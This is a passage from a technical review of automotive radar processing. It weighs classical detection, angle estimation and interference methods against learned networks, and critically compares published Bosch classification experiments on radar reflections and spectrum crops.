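Cozma and colleagues' rule is to calculate where good signal models exist and to learn elsewhere. Statistical theory supports this rule if the signal model is right and the car's computer can carry out the best calculation that follows from it. Detection on a real road often fails the first condition, and angle estimation with several reflectors can fail both.

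### When a network can only match the formula

If an engineer knows exactly how the measurements are distributed when a cell holds only noise and when it also holds an echo, the Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the detector that finds the most echoes at a given false-alarm rate. This detector divides the probability of the measurement with an echo by its probability without one, and reports an echo if the ratio exceeds a threshold. *CFARnet* (Diskin, Beer and colleagues, 2022) points out that a trained classifier approximates this test, so a network can at best equal it.

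The engineer usually doesn't know every relevant quantity, especially the noise level, and then no single detector is best in every case. The common remedy is to estimate the unknown quantities from the data and insert the estimates into the likelihood ratio. Diskin and colleagues note that this approach is sensitive to errors in the model, is generally not optimal when measurements are few, and can require slow numerical searches.

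The Fourier transform comes close to the ideal case for computing a step instead of learning it. The radar generates the chirp, so the waveform is known, and a small reflector returns a delayed and weakened copy. For each distance and speed, the transform multiplies the samples by the pattern that a reflector with those values would produce and adds up the results. The echo's contributions add in step while the noise partly cancels, so summing 512 by 256 samples improves the signal-to-noise ratio by up to 51 decibels. For a single point reflector in uniform noise, the location of the highest peak is the maximum likelihood estimate, the distance and speed that make the measured data most probable.

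*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automotive Radar Direction of Arrival Estimation* (Fuchs, Gardill and colleagues, 2022) models cars and pedestrians as collections of points whose echoes add up. The transform is linear, so it handles the sum as well as it handles each part. The usual model also assumes that a reflector stays in one range cell for the whole frame, which fails at high speed. A car closing at 80 km/h moves 36 centimetres in 16 milliseconds, or two cells of the example radar, which smears its peak. A better formula can correct this, because the movement can be calculated from the speed.

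### Where CFAR's assumptions fail

For CFAR the guarantee is narrower. Weinberg (2017), in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, reports that cell averaging is the optimal detector of its type if the noise in all cells is independent and follows the same exponential distribution. For a target of fluctuating strength, it detects the echo with probability

P = (1 + τ / (1 + S))^(−N)

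where S is the signal-to-noise ratio, N the number of neighbouring cells and τ the threshold factor divided by N. With 32 neighbours and a false-alarm probability of one in a million, an echo 20 decibels above the noise has an 84% chance of detection. A detector that knew the noise level exactly would reach 87%. As long as the assumptions hold, then, a network that tests single cells could gain three percentage points here at most.

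A second object nearby breaks the assumptions, which is how a car can hide a pedestrian beside it. If one of the 32 neighbours holds an equally strong echo, the same calculation gives a detection probability of 55%. If the neighbour's echo is ten times as strong, the probability is 13%.

The detector also fails at clutter edges, where a weakly reflecting area such as open road meets a strongly reflecting one such as a guard rail. If half of the neighbouring cells lie in clutter ten times as strong as the rest, an echo on the weak side has a 40% chance of detection instead of 84%, and a clutter cell on the strong side exceeds the threshold about 430 times as often as intended. Ordered-statistic CFAR copes better with a strong neighbour, but in Weinberg's simulations it controlled false alarms at clutter edges no better than this detector.

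Other variants avoid one failure but introduce the other. *A Low-Complexity Radar Detector Outperforming OS-CFAR for Indoor Drone Obstacle Avoidance* (2021) describes two that average the cells on each side separately. Using the greater average works well at clutter edges but misses targets that lie close together. Using the smaller one finds those targets but produces many false alarms at the edges. Choosing the right variant requires knowing what surrounds a cell, and that information isn't available at this stage of the chain.

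When the detector tests one part of a large object, it can count echoes from other parts as noise. A car 4.5 metres long covers 25 range cells of the example radar, while the excluded block in the typical layout described earlier is five cells, or 0.9 metres, wide. Echoes from strong objects also spill into more distant cells as ripples. *CT-CFAR* (2025) proposes a detector that records the area around each confirmed target and raises the penalty there.

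Even the exponential distribution is doubtful. It applies to a cell that contains many small reflectors of similar strength, and a cell 18 centimetres deep may contain only a few. Weinberg, who works on maritime radar, reports that the distribution of sea clutter changed radically as radar resolution became finer, and that the established detectors either no longer kept a constant false-alarm rate or lost too much sensitivity. Roads differ from the sea, but the same reasoning applies to them.

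A network can learn from whatever distribution occurs on the road. In simulations, *Learning to Detect with Constant False Alarm Rate* (2022) found that learned detectors did significantly better than the standard formula when the noise was not Gaussian. But the false-alarm rate of an ordinary network varied with the noise level, even in Gaussian noise, where the network was about as accurate as the formula. Training minimises the average error, so it can produce a network with many false alarms in one environment and few in another. This is a serious defect in a braking system, because a car may spend an hour in the environment with many false alarms.

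Diskin and colleagues address this by generating many examples for each noise level and penalising the network if the distribution of its outputs on pure noise differs from level to level. They also prove that, if the statistical model is correct, the best detector under this constraint approaches the classical one as the number of measurements grows.

### Angles and the Cramér-Rao bound

The Cramér-Rao bound is the classical benchmark for angle estimation. It is a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator, meaning one that is right on average. The bound is lower when a small change in the angle alters the measured phases more relative to the noise. A stronger echo or a wider row of antennas therefore reduces it.

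For the radar with twelve virtual antennas and an echo 20 decibels above the noise at each of them, the bound is about 0.11 degrees straight ahead. That is almost ninety times finer than the radar's resolution of 9.5 degrees, because locating one reflector is much easier than separating two. For a single reflector, a Fourier transform across the antennas gives the maximum likelihood estimate. When the echo is strong, this estimate reaches the bound, so a network can hardly improve on it.

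When one cell contains several reflectors, the signal model still holds, but the best calculation becomes too slow. *Performance Advantages of Deep Neural Networks for Angle of Arrival Estimation* (Bialer, Garnett and Tirer, 2019) shows that the number of operations in maximum likelihood estimation grows exponentially with the number of reflectors. For 16 antennas, four reflectors and steps of 0.1 degrees over a 50-degree field of view, the calculation takes tens of trillions of operations, while the paper's network takes about four million. In simulations with two reflectors, where the exact calculation was still feasible, the network matched it over a broad range of signal-to-noise ratios. So learning can make sense even where a good signal model exists, with the model supplying the training data. Cozma and colleagues' rule leaves out this case.

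The angle model can also be wrong. It treats the antennas as ideal points, but real antennas influence each other, and the sensor's cover and the car's bumper distort the phases further. These deviations vary between sensors, and Fuchs and colleagues measured 414 commercial sensors in an anechoic chamber to capture them. An engineer can put such measurements into a formula or into a network's training set.

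Reflections from the road are harder to correct. Levy-Israel, Bilik and Tabrikian (2023), in *MCRB on DOA Estimation for Automotive MIMO Radar*, note that car radars always receive them because the radars sit close to the ground. If a radar and a reflector are both half a metre above the road and 50 metres apart, the path via the road is only one centimetre longer than the direct one. Both echoes therefore fall into the same range cell, and the indirect one arrives from about one degree lower. One centimetre is two and a half wavelengths, and the difference grows as the car approaches the reflector, so the two echoes alternately reinforce and cancel each other.

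The ordinary Cramér-Rao bound does not account for this. Levy-Israel and colleagues derive a bound for an estimator that assumes a single path when there are two. It has an extra term, the squared distance between the true angle and the wrong angle the estimator converges to. A stronger echo reduces the rest of the bound but not this term, so the estimate becomes more precise around the wrong angle. Guard rails cause the same error horizontally, which can make a car appear to be in the next lane.

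A network trained on roads with such reflections might learn to correct for them, but it introduces its own error. Diskin, Eldar and Wiesel (2021), in *Learning to Estimate Without Bias*, explain that learned estimators perform best on average over their training set and can be badly off for particular values. If most training objects were straight ahead, for example, a network would tend to place the source of an ambiguous echo nearer the middle of the lane, where a braking system would react to it. Diskin, Eldar and Wiesel add a penalty for the mean error at each value and prove that the estimator then approaches the best unbiased one, given enough data generated from a correct model.

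### The information argument for learning

Let y be an object's class, x the raw samples and z the result of some processing step. The data processing inequality says

I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. No processing of the samples can add information about the class. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching statement for classifiers with two classes: the best possible classifier for processed data never makes fewer errors than the best possible classifier for the original data. The reason is that a classifier with the original data could always carry out the processing step itself.

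The two sides are equal if the step is reversible, as the Fourier transform is. CFAR isn't reversible, and neither is replacing the antenna phases with a list of angles. Discarding data matters only if the data contain information about the object. Huang, Prabhakara and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar*, trained networks on a million radar frames, recorded on foot and by bicycle, to predict which parts of the surrounding space were occupied. After transforms along all four axes, discarding the phase of every cell halved the data and made no measurable difference. Applying a CFAR threshold raised the error measure used in training, the loss, by 31.5%, and replacing the antenna data with angle estimates raised it by 28%. Either change raised the loss more than a tenfold cut in training data would have. The CFAR threshold was loose, with a nominal false-alarm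 probability of 5%, so a stricter one would discard more. But the task was mapping, and a classifier of objects already found may depend less on the weak cells.

The inequality also explains why the RCS values helped Cozma and colleagues' network. RCS is calculated from the raw samples, so it cannot add information to them. But centring each crop on its strongest peak removes the object's distance, which a network would need to correct the echo's strength. The RCS values restore some of the lost information.

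In principle, the first layer of a network could compute the Fourier transform exactly, because each output of the transform is a weighted sum of the samples with fixed weights, and a layer computes weighted sums before its nonlinear step. For a chirp of 512 samples, the layer would need 262,144 complex multiplications, compared with about 2,300 for the fast Fourier transform.

Training may not find those weights. When Huang and colleagues left out the transform that measures velocity, the loss rose by 22.5%. When they also shuffled the order of the chirps, which destroys all information about velocity, the total rise was only slightly larger, at 23.1%. Their network, a standard transformer, had evidently learned almost nothing about velocity from the untransformed data, although the data contained all the information.

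### Why processing can still help

The inequality compares the best possible classifiers, which nobody has in practice. Turgeman and Tirer study a simple classifier that learns the average measurement of each of two classes and assigns every new measurement to the nearer average. They prove that, for any finite and balanced training set, some processing step reduces the error, at least under an approximation that is accurate for data with many dimensions. The step removes dimensions that contain only noise and keeps everything that distinguishes the classes. Its benefit approaches zero as the training set grows.

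Their error formula gives a rough estimate for radar. Suppose the best possible classifier for two classes errs in 2.3% of cases, and a crop of 32 by 32 cells contains everything that distinguishes them. With 1,000 training examples per class, the simple classifier errs in 3% of cases on the crop and in 32% on the full spectrum of 131,072 cells. With a million examples per class, its error on the full spectrum falls to 2.4%. Real networks use data better than this classifier, so the gap will close at a different number of examples, but the calculation shows why a crop can beat the full spectrum even though it contains no more information. The result also depends on the crop being complete, which CFAR can't guarantee.

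In *DEEPREFLECS*, published five years earlier, Ulrich, Gläser and Timm (2020), also at Bosch, accepted the information argument against handcrafted features. They blamed the poor performance of existing classifiers on the information lost in such features. But they trained their network on reflections rather than spectra, for four practical reasons.

The advantage of raw data is "mainly theoretical" and assumes unlimited training data and an unlimited network. This theoretical point still holds, though the amount of available data has changed. Huang and colleagues found an advantage for unthresholded data with one million frames, while Cozma and colleagues had about 45,000 training examples. Huang and colleagues also estimate that their type of network would need around 100 million frames to reach its potential, with the loss falling by about 20% for every tenfold increase in frames.

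The second reason is that storing and transmitting spectra can increase the memory and bandwidth required by orders of magnitude. This was the case in 2020, and it depends on the chips and on where in the car the classifier runs. The increase is much smaller for crops. A crop has 1,024 values, while the format Ulrich and colleagues suggest, a list of 64 reflections with five values each, has 320.

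Third, large inputs require large networks, which overfit, or learn peculiarities of the training set, when labelled examples are scarce. Theory links input size to overfitting, but the size of the networks was a design choice. Cozma and colleagues later used an automatic search to find a network for crops with about 25,000 parameters, a seventh as many as their hand-designed network needed for similar accuracy. That is still about twenty times the 1,284 in Ulrich and colleagues' network. Labels have become easier to obtain for some tasks, since Huang and colleagues took theirs from a laser scanner, but a laser scanner doesn't record whether an object is a can or a kerb.

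The fourth reason is that spectra depend on the sensor and its modulation, so each new version of a radar might need its own training data. This dependence is physical and will not go away. A car that covers 25 range cells at a bandwidth of 850 MHz covers about seven at 250 MHz. How much retraining this requires has to be measured. Huang and colleagues trained one network on recordings with three different radar settings, and found that separate networks for each setting had a loss 3 to 6% higher. All the recordings came from one type of radar, though, so they don't show how much retraining a change of antennas would require.

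### Does a chain of modules need less evidence?

Safety testing provides another theoretical argument for separate steps. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, whose company Mobileye sells driver-assistance systems, compare a network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands with a system made of modules in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016). If a dangerous failure requires several modules to fail at once, and the failures are nearly independent, the probabilities multiply. Three modules that each fail once in a million cases would fail together about once in 10¹⁸ cases, and engineers could establish this by testing each module on a few million examples. To establish the same failure rate for a single network, they would have to observe on the order of 10¹⁸ cases.

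The argument doesn't apply to the steps inside one radar. If CFAR misses a child, the later steps cannot recover the detection. A failure at one step is therefore enough to cause a miss, and the steps' failure probabilities add up instead of multiplying. The proof does apply to a camera and a radar that detect obstacles independently, and the radar in such a pair could use a full-chain network.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that a system is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than one elsewhere, reasoning that dangerous vehicles are close. This is doubtful for radar, since a stopped car straight ahead is one of the harder objects to separate from its surroundings.

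### What theory leaves to experiment

Theory helps least with grouping reflections into objects. A Kalman filter tracks an object optimally if the object moves as the model assumes and the errors are Gaussian, but the filter must first be given the reflections that belong to that object. Cozma and colleagues' position rule was sufficient for their measurements, but for harder cases they suggest distance measures that account for the uncertainty of each reflection. These measures have a firm basis for point objects, but on a car the strongest reflection can jump from the bumper to a wheel between two frames, and no simple model predicts when.

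Interference from other cars' radars, which Fuchs and colleagues name among the open challenges, has a good model because the other signal is also a chirp. If a chirp of equal steepness falls while the example radar's chirp rises, the disturbance lasts about 0.3 microseconds and spoils two or three of 512 samples. A formula can cut these out and fill the gap. If both chirps rise and their rates differ by only a tenth, the disturbance covers about 50 samples, and cutting them all out also damages the echoes. Either way, it is best to remove interference before the Fourier transform, which spreads a short burst over many distances and so raises the CFAR threshold at those distances. Engineers can simulate any number of such encounters, so training data for a network is easy to produce.

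For classification, the Neyman-Pearson approach would require the distribution of echoes from every kind of car, pedestrian and piece of scrap metal, which nobody has specified. The case for learning is therefore strongest for this step, and the dispute is about what input the learned classifier should receive.

| Step | What theory favours | What only experiment can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | CFAR for isolated reflectors in uniform noise; a network with a constrained false-alarm rate for large objects and clutter | How often real roads break the assumptions, and whether the constraint holds on roads missing from the training data |
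| Angle | A formula for one reflector per cell; a network trained on the signal model for several | Whether training can correct for bumpers and road reflections without a pull towards common angles |
| Grouping | A statistical distance for point objects; no clear favourite for large ones | Whether a learned grouping separates a pedestrian from a parked car more reliably |
| Classification | A network, with the richest input that the training set can support | How many examples a spectrum needs before it beats a list of reflections |
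| Interference removal | A formula for short bursts; a network trained on simulated interference for long ones | Whether the repaired signal still contains the weak echoes |

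## Test-track experiments on classifying objects already detected

The simplest way to compare learned features with handcrafted ones is to keep the rest of the processing chain the same. Formulas find the reflections and group them into objects, and each classifier then labels the same objects. Researchers at Bosch ran most of the published experiments of this kind between 2019 and 2023, driving a car with a front-mounted radar towards parked cars, crash-test dummies and scrap metal. Learned features did better, but few of the experiments tested a classifier with handcrafted features, so the evidence for this is weaker than one would expect from the number of papers. The evidence is stronger that a network classifies objects better when it receives part of the spectrum as well as the reflections.

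### DeepReflecs, a network for lists of reflections

Ulrich and colleagues trained their network, DeepReflecs, to distinguish cars, pedestrians, cyclists and "non-obstacles", their term for objects a car can drive over. In each recording the test car drove towards one object and braked shortly before reaching it. The cars and non-obstacles were stationary. Dummies replaced pedestrians and cyclists and moved across the car's path, so their radial velocity was little help in identifying them. The recordings contain 1,890 tracks, each a series of measurements of one object, with about 214,000 measurements from less than 75 metres away. Ulrich and colleagues assigned whole tracks to training (60%), validation (20%) or testing (20%), which keeps nearly identical neighbouring measurements from appearing in both the training and the test data.

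A network for reflections has to cope with lists of any length, in any order. DeepReflecs does this in five steps:

1. Each reflection enters as five numbers: its position along two axes fixed to the object, its RCS, its range, and its radial velocity corrected for the car's own motion. A layer turns these into 16 new numbers, using the same 96 parameters for every reflection.
2. For each of the 16 numbers, the network finds the largest value among all the reflections and attaches these 16 maxima to every reflection, which then has 32 numbers. Ulrich and colleagues call this the global context layer. If one number encodes sideways position, each reflection now carries both its own position and that of the outermost reflection, from which later layers can work out the object's width.
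3. Another shared layer, with 1,056 parameters, combines each reflection's own numbers with the attached maxima into 32 new ones.
4. The network again keeps only the largest value of each number, which reduces the whole list to 32 values. A maximum doesn't depend on the order of a list or on its length.
5. A last layer with 132 parameters computes the probabilities of the four classes.

Adding up the layers gives the total of 1,284 parameters.

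Ulrich and colleagues compared this network with a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote on the class. The forest received thirteen handcrafted features per object, including the number of reflections, their average RCS and range, the object's extent, and the spread of ranges and radial velocities. The researchers also trained an image-style network on a grid of 11 by 11 cells around the object, with the summed RCS and the average velocity in each cell. The table gives the percentage of single measurements that each classifier got right. The last row is the unweighted average of the four classes.

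| | Forest, handcrafted features | Grid network | DeepReflecs | DeepReflecs without global context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All measurements | 90.4 | 84.3 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| Car | 96.6 | 86.6 | 95.8 | 94.9 |
| Pedestrian | 78.5 | 61.9 | 83.9 | 87.3 |
| Cyclist | 47.0 | 54.7 | 71.4 | 58.9 |
| Non-obstacle | 92.0 | 95.4 | 97.6 | 96.4 |
| Average of the four classes | 78.5 | 74.7 | 87.2 | 84.3 |

The grid network did badly even though it had 232,628 parameters, probably because a few reflections leave most of the 121 cells empty. DeepReflecs beat the forest by three points overall and by almost nine when every class counts equally. The overall gap is smaller because cars make up more than half of all measurements and cyclists only 6%.

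For emergency braking, the error rate on non-obstacles may matter more than the error rate on cyclists. The forest misclassified 8.0% of measurements of harmless objects, and DeepReflecs misclassified 2.4%. The forest still did better on cars, with 3.4% misclassified against 4.2%. Percentages per class don't show which mistakes would affect braking, but Ulrich and colleagues report that the classifiers often confused pedestrians and cyclists with non-obstacles as well as with each other.

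The global context layer has no parameters of its own, and it produced most of the improvement on cyclists. It also lowered accuracy on pedestrians by more than three points, so it partly shifted errors from one class to another.

### How much of the gain comes from learned features

Some of the gap between the forest and DeepReflecs may come from the training data. Ulrich and colleagues repeated the rarer examples when they trained the networks, pedestrians and cyclists twice and non-obstacles four times, so non-obstacles made up about half of the networks' training examples but only a quarter of the recordings. For the forest, they list 100 trees and otherwise a software library's default settings, and mention no repetition. If the forest trained on the original mixture, it would have favoured cars, the most common class, over cyclists, the rarest, which is the pattern in the table. This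 part of the gap would not be evidence about the features, because an engineer can change the mixture for any classifier. But the mixture can't easily explain the three-point gap in overall accuracy, because training on the original mixture should have helped the forest on test data with the same mixture.

The test set also has less independent data than its number of measurements implies, because it holds only a fifth of the 275 cyclist tracks, or 55, and measurements within a track resemble each other. In the worst case, where a classifier gets each track entirely right or entirely wrong, the standard error of the difference between two classifiers is about nine points for cyclists and seven for pedestrians. Even then, the 24-point gain on cyclists is probably too large to be chance, but the five-point gain on pedestrians might not be.

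Better handcrafted features would have made the comparison harder. The forest's thirteen features come from a classifier that Prophet and colleagues published in 2018 to pick out pedestrians. In *CNN based Road User Detection using the 3D Radar Cube*, Palffy, Dong and colleagues (2020) tested the same classifier alongside one that Schumann and colleagues designed for several classes of road user. They collected their data during about an hour of city driving rather than on a test track, using a Continental radar and labels from a stereo camera. They trained on one drive of about half an hour and tested on another, on a different day and route.

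Their own system, the RTCNet described earlier, classifies each moving reflection from a block of the radar tensor before any grouping. Each block measures 5 range cells by 5 azimuth cells by 32 velocity cells. The first layers condense the block into one description of the velocities around the reflection. Further layers detect patterns along the velocity axis, such as the spread caused by swinging legs. The last layers add the reflection's range, angle, speed and RCS and compute the class. Ten such networks, each trained to separate either two classes from each other or one class from the rest, vote on the result.

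Palffy and colleagues scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of a classifier's pedestrian labels (for example) that are right with the share of real pedestrians it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1. These are the averages over pedestrians, cyclists, cars and everything else, counted per reflection:

| Classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Forest with Prophet's features | 0.61 |
| Forest with Schumann's features | 0.68 |
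| RTCNet without the block from the radar tensor | 0.61 |
| RTCNet as a single network | 0.67 |
| RTCNet with ten networks voting | 0.70 |

The two sets of handcrafted features scored 0.07 apart, while the full RTCNet beat the better set by only 0.02. A single RTCNet network did slightly worse than that set. A forest with Schumann's features would therefore quite possibly have come closer to DeepReflecs than the forest Ulrich and colleagues used, although nobody has published that comparison.

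Without the block, RTCNet did no better than Prophet's features. This doesn't contradict the result for DeepReflecs, because the reduced RTCNet received one reflection at a time, whereas DeepReflecs and both forests worked with the whole group. The drop from 0.70 to 0.61 is better evidence for the value of the radar tensor, because one input was removed while the data and most of the method stayed the same.

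When Palffy and colleagues scored whole objects instead of reflections, RTCNet's lead over Schumann's features widened, with scores of 0.56 and 0.48. But the systems also group reflections differently. The forests need a group of at least two reflections to compute any features, and 41.5% of the pedestrians in the training data returned only one. RTCNet can keep a single reflection that it has classified as a pedestrian, and it can use a wide grouping radius for cars and a narrow one for pedestrians. Most of the gain came from cars (0.47 against 0.31) and pedestrians (0.61 against 0.54), and RTCNet was slightly worse on cyclists. Palffy and colleagues credit the gain mainly to classifying reflections before grouping them, which is separate from the use of learned features.

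### Classifying a piece of the spectrum

Patel, Rambach and colleagues at Bosch had already tried to bypass the list of reflections in 2019. In *Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Automotive Radar Spectra*, they used CFAR only to find each object and then classified the part of the range-azimuth spectrum around it. They placed seven objects on a test track: a car, a motorbike, a bicycle, a baby carriage, a construction barrier, a rubbish container and a stop sign. All seven were stationary, so the network could not use micro-Doppler. They trained the network on straight passes of the test car through the scene and tested it on curved ones.

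Each crop covers 5 metres in range and about half a radian in angle, in 64 by 66 cells. The radar has 16 virtual antennas, so by the rule given earlier it can separate only about four directions within that angle, and most of the 66 columns repeat information from their neighbours. The same angle also covers more metres the farther away the object is, so a crop of a distant object is more likely to include other objects. Patel and colleagues tried three inputs to deal with this:

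- The plain crop gave an accuracy of 59.7%, averaged over the classes.
- Adding a map of each cell's distance from the centre in metres raised this to 62.8%.
- Fading out all cells more than 2.5 metres from the centre, without the separate map, gave 65.3%.

Guessing would be right one time in seven. The network also did better than two simpler methods, nearest neighbours and a support vector machine, on the same crops. The gain from fading comes from a short geometric formula that the network could in principle have learned, but evidently did not learn well enough from 39,000 training examples. Patel and colleagues concluded that a mixture of data-driven and model-based methods "may have the greatest chance for success", particularly when training data are limited. They also noted that, without a good classifier based on reflections for comparison, they couldn't tell whether the spectrum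 or the stronger network had produced the advantage.

Cozma and colleagues switched to range-Doppler crops and used objects more relevant to emergency braking. They recorded eight types of parked car, moving pedestrian and bicycle dummies, and metal objects small enough to drive over: a drinks can, corner reflectors (metal shapes that return a strong echo) and short pieces of metal profile. The network receives a crop of 32 by 32 cells from the spectrum, selected using the reflections that the tracker has assigned to the object.

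DeepHybrid, their network, has two branches. One processes the crop like an image. The other takes a list of 30 RCS values, one for each reflection, with zeros in the unused places. Much like DeepReflecs, it applies the same small layers to every value and keeps the maxima. The last layers combine the output of both branches. Cozma and colleagues trained each version ten times from different starting values and report the average over the four classes:

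| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Spectrum crop and RCS (DeepHybrid) | 89.9% |
| Spectrum crop only | 84.2% |
| RCS only | 61.4% |
| Nearest neighbours instead of a network | 77.3% |

Adding the radar cross-section (RCS) values removed more than a third of the errors and required only 560 extra parameters. Accuracy rose from 65% to 77% on two-wheelers and from 80.4% to 87.4% on pedestrians, although the network still confused the two classes with or without RCS. RCS alone classified objects poorly, and its results varied by about ten points between runs. The nearest-neighbour method, which compares a new example with the four most similar ones in the training set, gives a baseline without learned features, but it is a weak substitute for features chosen by a radar engineer. DeepHybrid beat this method by 13 points, but the network with the crop alone beat it by only 7, so the comparison somewhat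 overstates DeepHybrid's advantage.

RCS mattered much less in the city recordings. When Palffy and colleagues removed it from RTCNet, the F1 score fell only from 0.70 to 0.69, probably because RTCNet also receives each reflection's range, which DeepHybrid's centred crops lack.

### The architecture search

Cozma and colleagues first designed the spectrum branch by hand, producing a network with almost 101,000 parameters. They then used a program to search for a better one. The program started from a simple network and changed it at random, by adding or removing layers or by altering the size, spacing and number of the filters that slide across the crop. It trained each variant and judged it by its accuracy on the validation data, its number of parameters, and the number of multiplications it needed per crop. It then made further variants from those that did well.

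Because the three criteria conflict, the search produces a Pareto front, the set of networks that can't be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another. The program tried 1,000 networks in two hours on ten graphics processors, or 72 seconds of processor time per network. Cozma and colleagues picked one that was slightly more accurate than the hand-made design and had a seventh of the parameters, though it needed somewhat more multiplications. The chosen network uses fewer but larger filters, and shrinks the crop once at the start instead of in several stages.

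The search covered only the spectrum branch, and the researchers attached the RCS branch afterwards. It used the validation data to choose among 1,000 candidates, which tends to favour networks that happen to suit those data. The accuracy of 84.2% comes from separate test data, so this bias doesn't affect it. The search can avoid weeks of redesign when the radar changes, as long as labelled recordings from the new sensor exist.

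### Did the two Bosch studies use the same recordings?

The data behind DeepReflecs and DeepHybrid look alike. Both consist of approaches that end just before the object, with dummies and drinks cans, and the numbers of tracks are strikingly close for two of the classes:

| Class | DeepReflecs | DeepHybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 574 | 573 |
| Non-obstacle or overridable | 699 | 689 |
| Pedestrian | 342 | 223 |
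| Cyclist or two-wheeler | 275 | 178 |

DeepHybrid has about 65% as many tracks as DeepReflecs in both of the remaining classes. All this is unlikely to be chance, and the two teams may well have used data from the same measurement campaign, though neither team says so. Ulrich and colleagues describe their radar as a commercial sensor, while Cozma and colleagues describe theirs as a prototype. DeepHybrid's data also contain only about 65,000 measurements, less than a third as many as DeepReflecs's.

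The published accuracies of DeepReflecs and DeepHybrid are not comparable, even if the recordings overlap. DeepReflecs reports 93.4% with all measurements weighted equally, and DeepHybrid reports 89.9% with all classes weighted equally. With classes weighted equally, DeepReflecs scores 87.2%, which is lower than DeepHybrid. The studies also selected measurements differently, which could account for a gap of that size in either direction. DeepReflecs was not compared with any method that used spectra, and DeepHybrid was not compared with any that used handcrafted features, so the two studies together don't establish how a forest compares with a network on spectra.

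### Reflections with and without the spectrum

*Histogram-based Deep Learning for Automotive Radar* (Tatarchenko and Rambach, 2023), a Bosch study, used about 189,000 measurements collected not only on test tracks but also in cities, on rural roads and on motorways. The study added a fifth class, underridable, for bridges and street lights, and used a radar that measured elevation. It compared classifiers that received only reflections with classifiers that also received a crop of the spectrum.

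Their method, RefHist, is simpler than DeepReflecs. It takes six quantities per reflection (range, radial velocity, RCS and three position coordinates) and divides the usual span of each into 20 bins. It then counts how many of an object's reflections fall into each bin, and three ordinary network layers turn the resulting 120 counts into a class. For the comparison, Tatarchenko and Rambach used a version of DeepReflecs with one additional layer, which had worked better in all their tests. The table shows the percentage of measurements classified correctly, with the average over all five classes in the last column.

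| Classifier | Parameters | Pedestrian | Two-wheeler | Overridable | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReflecs | 2,989 | 83 | 80 | 84 | 87 |
| RefHist | 2,293 | 87 | 87 | 87 | 90 |
| DeepReflecs and spectrum | 32,429 | 89 | 94 | 90 | 93 |
| RefHist and spectrum | 32,069 | 89 | 95 | 90 | 94 |

Adding the spectrum removed almost half of DeepReflecs's errors and 40% of RefHist's. Classification improved most for two-wheelers, probably because their turning wheels spread the echo over velocities that a handful of reflections doesn't capture. The classifiers with spectra are also eleven to fourteen times as large, but size alone probably doesn't explain the gain. When Tatarchenko and Rambach enlarged RefHist to 5,093 parameters without giving it the spectrum, accuracy rose only from 90% to 91%. They didn't try a reflection-only network of 32,000 parameters, but the gain from extra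 parameters was already small.

RefHist did slightly better than DeepReflecs, even though its histograms are handcrafted and discard which RCS value belongs to the same reflection as which velocity. DeepReflecs keeps that information, so learning features for each reflection was probably not the main source of its advantage. Tatarchenko and Rambach suggest that the links between a reflection's values may not matter much for this task, or that DeepReflecs makes poor use of them. Perhaps the thirteen features of the 2020 forest were too coarse, and a fuller handcrafted summary would have closed much of the gap. Training a forest on the 120 histogram counts would be an easy test of this, but the study doesn't include that experiment.

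RefHist also coped better than DeepReflecs with faulty input. Tatarchenko and Rambach removed 5% of the sideways position values from the test data. RefHist left the missing values out of its counts and lost almost no accuracy. DeepReflecs needs a number in every place, so the researchers inserted zeros, and its accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. Removing 5% of the values affects many objects, since one with 13 reflections has about an even chance of losing at least one value, and a single wrong value can change a maximum. Both networks had trained only on complete data, and training with gaps might well have made DeepReflecs more robust.

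The counts also help trace individual errors. In one recording, RefHist classified a manhole cover as underridable. When Tatarchenko and Rambach deleted the highest elevation value, the class changed to overridable, which was correct, so one bad elevation estimate had caused the mistake. The error would not have affected braking, because a car should drive on in either case, but the same check would work if a network mistook a manhole cover for a car.

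### What these recordings can't show

Few of the experiments test whether a classifier recognises a new object of a known kind. Patel and colleagues had one object per class in 2019, so their network could have learned to recognise that particular bicycle rather than bicycles in general. Cozma and colleagues kept each recording within one of the three data sets, but they approached the same eight types of car and the same few metal objects repeatedly, so the test data probably contain objects familiar from training. In *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra*, Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy can fall when the scene and objects change, using the sensor and the kind of crop from 2019. Their network was 81.7% accurate on new recordings of the scene it had trained on, but 59.4% accurate in a rearranged scene with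 different pedestrians and different models of car, bicycle and motorbike. This 22-point drop is larger than any difference between rival classifiers in the Bosch studies, apart from the one on cyclists.

The use of dummies is another limitation. A dummy that moves sideways on a platform shows little of the leg movement that helps a radar recognise a person, which may make the task harder than on a real road. Cozma and colleagues mention this difficulty. Dummies also make the task easier in one respect, because real pedestrians vary more in size, clothing, gait and what they carry.

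The accuracy figures also average over the whole approach. At 80 km/h, a braking system has to decide about 35 metres before a stopped car, as calculated earlier. Many of the measurements come from closer in, where the echo is strong and the object returns more reflections, so the average may overstate the accuracy at the distance where the system has to decide.

Almost all of the figures refer to single measurements, while a braking system can combine several. In 2019, Patel and colleagues tested this by taking a vote over the network's successive classifications. Voting over one second raised the accuracy "by 18%", and with long enough windows classification became almost perfect. At one measurement every 57 milliseconds, a second contains 17 votes. If each vote had independently had a 65% chance of being right, the majority would have been right in about 90% of cases. The observed result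 was 77% or 83%, depending on whether the 18% is relative or in percentage points. The errors were thus not evenly spread. The network repeatedly misclassified some objects, or objects seen from some angles, which makes false braking hard to predict from the accuracy of single measurements. The longest window they examined in detail was four seconds, but the test with a stopped car at 80 km/h allows only 3.4 seconds, and the one with the hidden child about half a second.

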